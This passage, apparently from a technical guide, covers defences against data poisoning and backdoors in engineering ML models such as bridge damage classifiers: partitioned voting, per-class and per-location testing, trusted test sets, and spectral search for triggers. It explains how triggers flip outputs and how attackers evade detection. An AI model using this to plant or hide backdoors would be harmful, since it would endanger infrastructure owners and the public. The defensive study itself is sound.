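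*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the voting by using each record in several models, and proves stronger guarantees. Further gains may be small. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues from an unproved conjecture that splitting and voting is already close to the best possible defence if each model learns from as little data as possible.

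A hijacked logger is a different problem because it can supply hundreds of poisoned recordings. If the software scatters 250 of them at random over 101 parts, they will reach about 93 parts and the guarantee will be worthless. The owner could instead put all the recordings from one logger into the same part, so that the attacker corrupts only one model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the guarantee to data in which records depend on one another, as recordings from one bridge do. It requires that no record influence which part another goes to, and it shows that the number of parts one poisoned item can affect depends on how the data is divided. However, if the data is divided by logger, a bridge with 12 loggers will provide at most 12 parts, and each model would be trained on data from only one section of the bridge.

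Capacity models predict a number, so their owners could take the median prediction instead of a vote. With nine models, an attacker who corrupts four cannot push the median outside the range of the other five. But dividing the 105 tests of jacketed columns into nine parts would leave each model with about 12 tests for learning the effects of 17 inputs, which is far too few.

### Testing the finished model

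The owner should score each class separately, because overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognise a rare class. The test also needs enough recordings of damaged structures to give a useful estimate of the miss rate. If a model detects the damage in all ten such recordings, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If it detects the damage in all of 100, the limit falls to 3 per cent.

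Even a score for one class can hide a targeted attack. If a test contains 100 recordings of damage and the model misses only the five from one joint, its detection rate is 95 per cent, even though it detected none of the damage at that joint. The owner should therefore also break the results down by location, sensor and type of damage. For a capacity model, the owner should average the errors for each type of column, keeping their signs, to see whether the model overestimates the capacity of that type.

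All these tests depend on test data that nobody has tampered with. Müller and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing a model's settings, by testing on held-back training data, does not work against poisoning because the held-back data may also contain forged records. The owner therefore needs a trusted test set, checked by people who do not supply the training data. As few people as possible should know what is in it, because an attacker who knows the test cases can poison the model without affecting its results on them. Koh and colleagues assumed that their attackers knew the test data.

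A trusted set can be small if it covers the right cases. Checking a model's predictions for slender columns requires tests of slender columns, not stocky ones, but four may be enough. If such tests typically differ from a good model's predictions by 10 per cent, the average of four is uncertain by about 5 per cent, so four new tests at an independent laboratory would clearly reveal an overestimate of 20 per cent.

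The owner can also use a trusted set to search for bad training records. A method called DUTI looks for the records that most influence the model's error on that set. In tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, DUTI generally did well with linear regression, even against stealthy attacks, but it performed poorly on one house-price dataset.

### Searching for a trigger

A trusted set will not reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger. An engineer can search for a backdoor by looking for a small change to the input that makes the model switch many recordings to the same label. In the bridge classifier with the backdoor, a recording with a 2 per cent frequency drop scores 1, and the weight on the tone is −3. Adding the tone at just over a third of the trigger's strength therefore switches the answer to "healthy". If the weight were zero, the tone would not change the answer at any strength.

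A real model has too many inputs to try every change. Granziol and Flynn instead calculate how sharply the model's error responds to small changes in the input, and look for a direction in which the response is unusually strong. In their theory, a backdoor can add a spike of height

λ = 2·D / (a²·s)

where D is the increase in error that the trigger causes, s is the number of input values it changes and a is the size of each change. A small, faint trigger with a large effect therefore leaves a tall spike. A trigger that changes 100 times as many values by the same amount leaves a spike only a hundredth as high. An object fixed to a plate, like the one in the CEA-List experiment, changes many measurements at once and might be hard to find this way.

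Granziol and Flynn found such spikes in experiments on image classifiers, but they describe their detection algorithms as preliminary. Earlier researchers had looked for spikes in the response to changes in the model's parameters, but in Granziol and Flynn's example that response hardly changed after poisoning. They also cite work by Hong and colleagues in which backdoors written directly into the parameters left signs up to 100 times smaller.

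A search of the inputs also cannot find a trigger that never appears in them, such as the electromagnetic pulse described earlier. It can raise false alarms, because some triggers affect even models trained only on clean data, as in the earlier study of traffic forecasts.

An engineer has to judge whether the model's response makes physical sense. A damage classifier should react strongly to a drop in natural frequency. If it also switches to "healthy" whenever a faint tone appears at a frequency unrelated to the bridge, the owner should take the classifier out of service and examine the training recordings that contain the tone.
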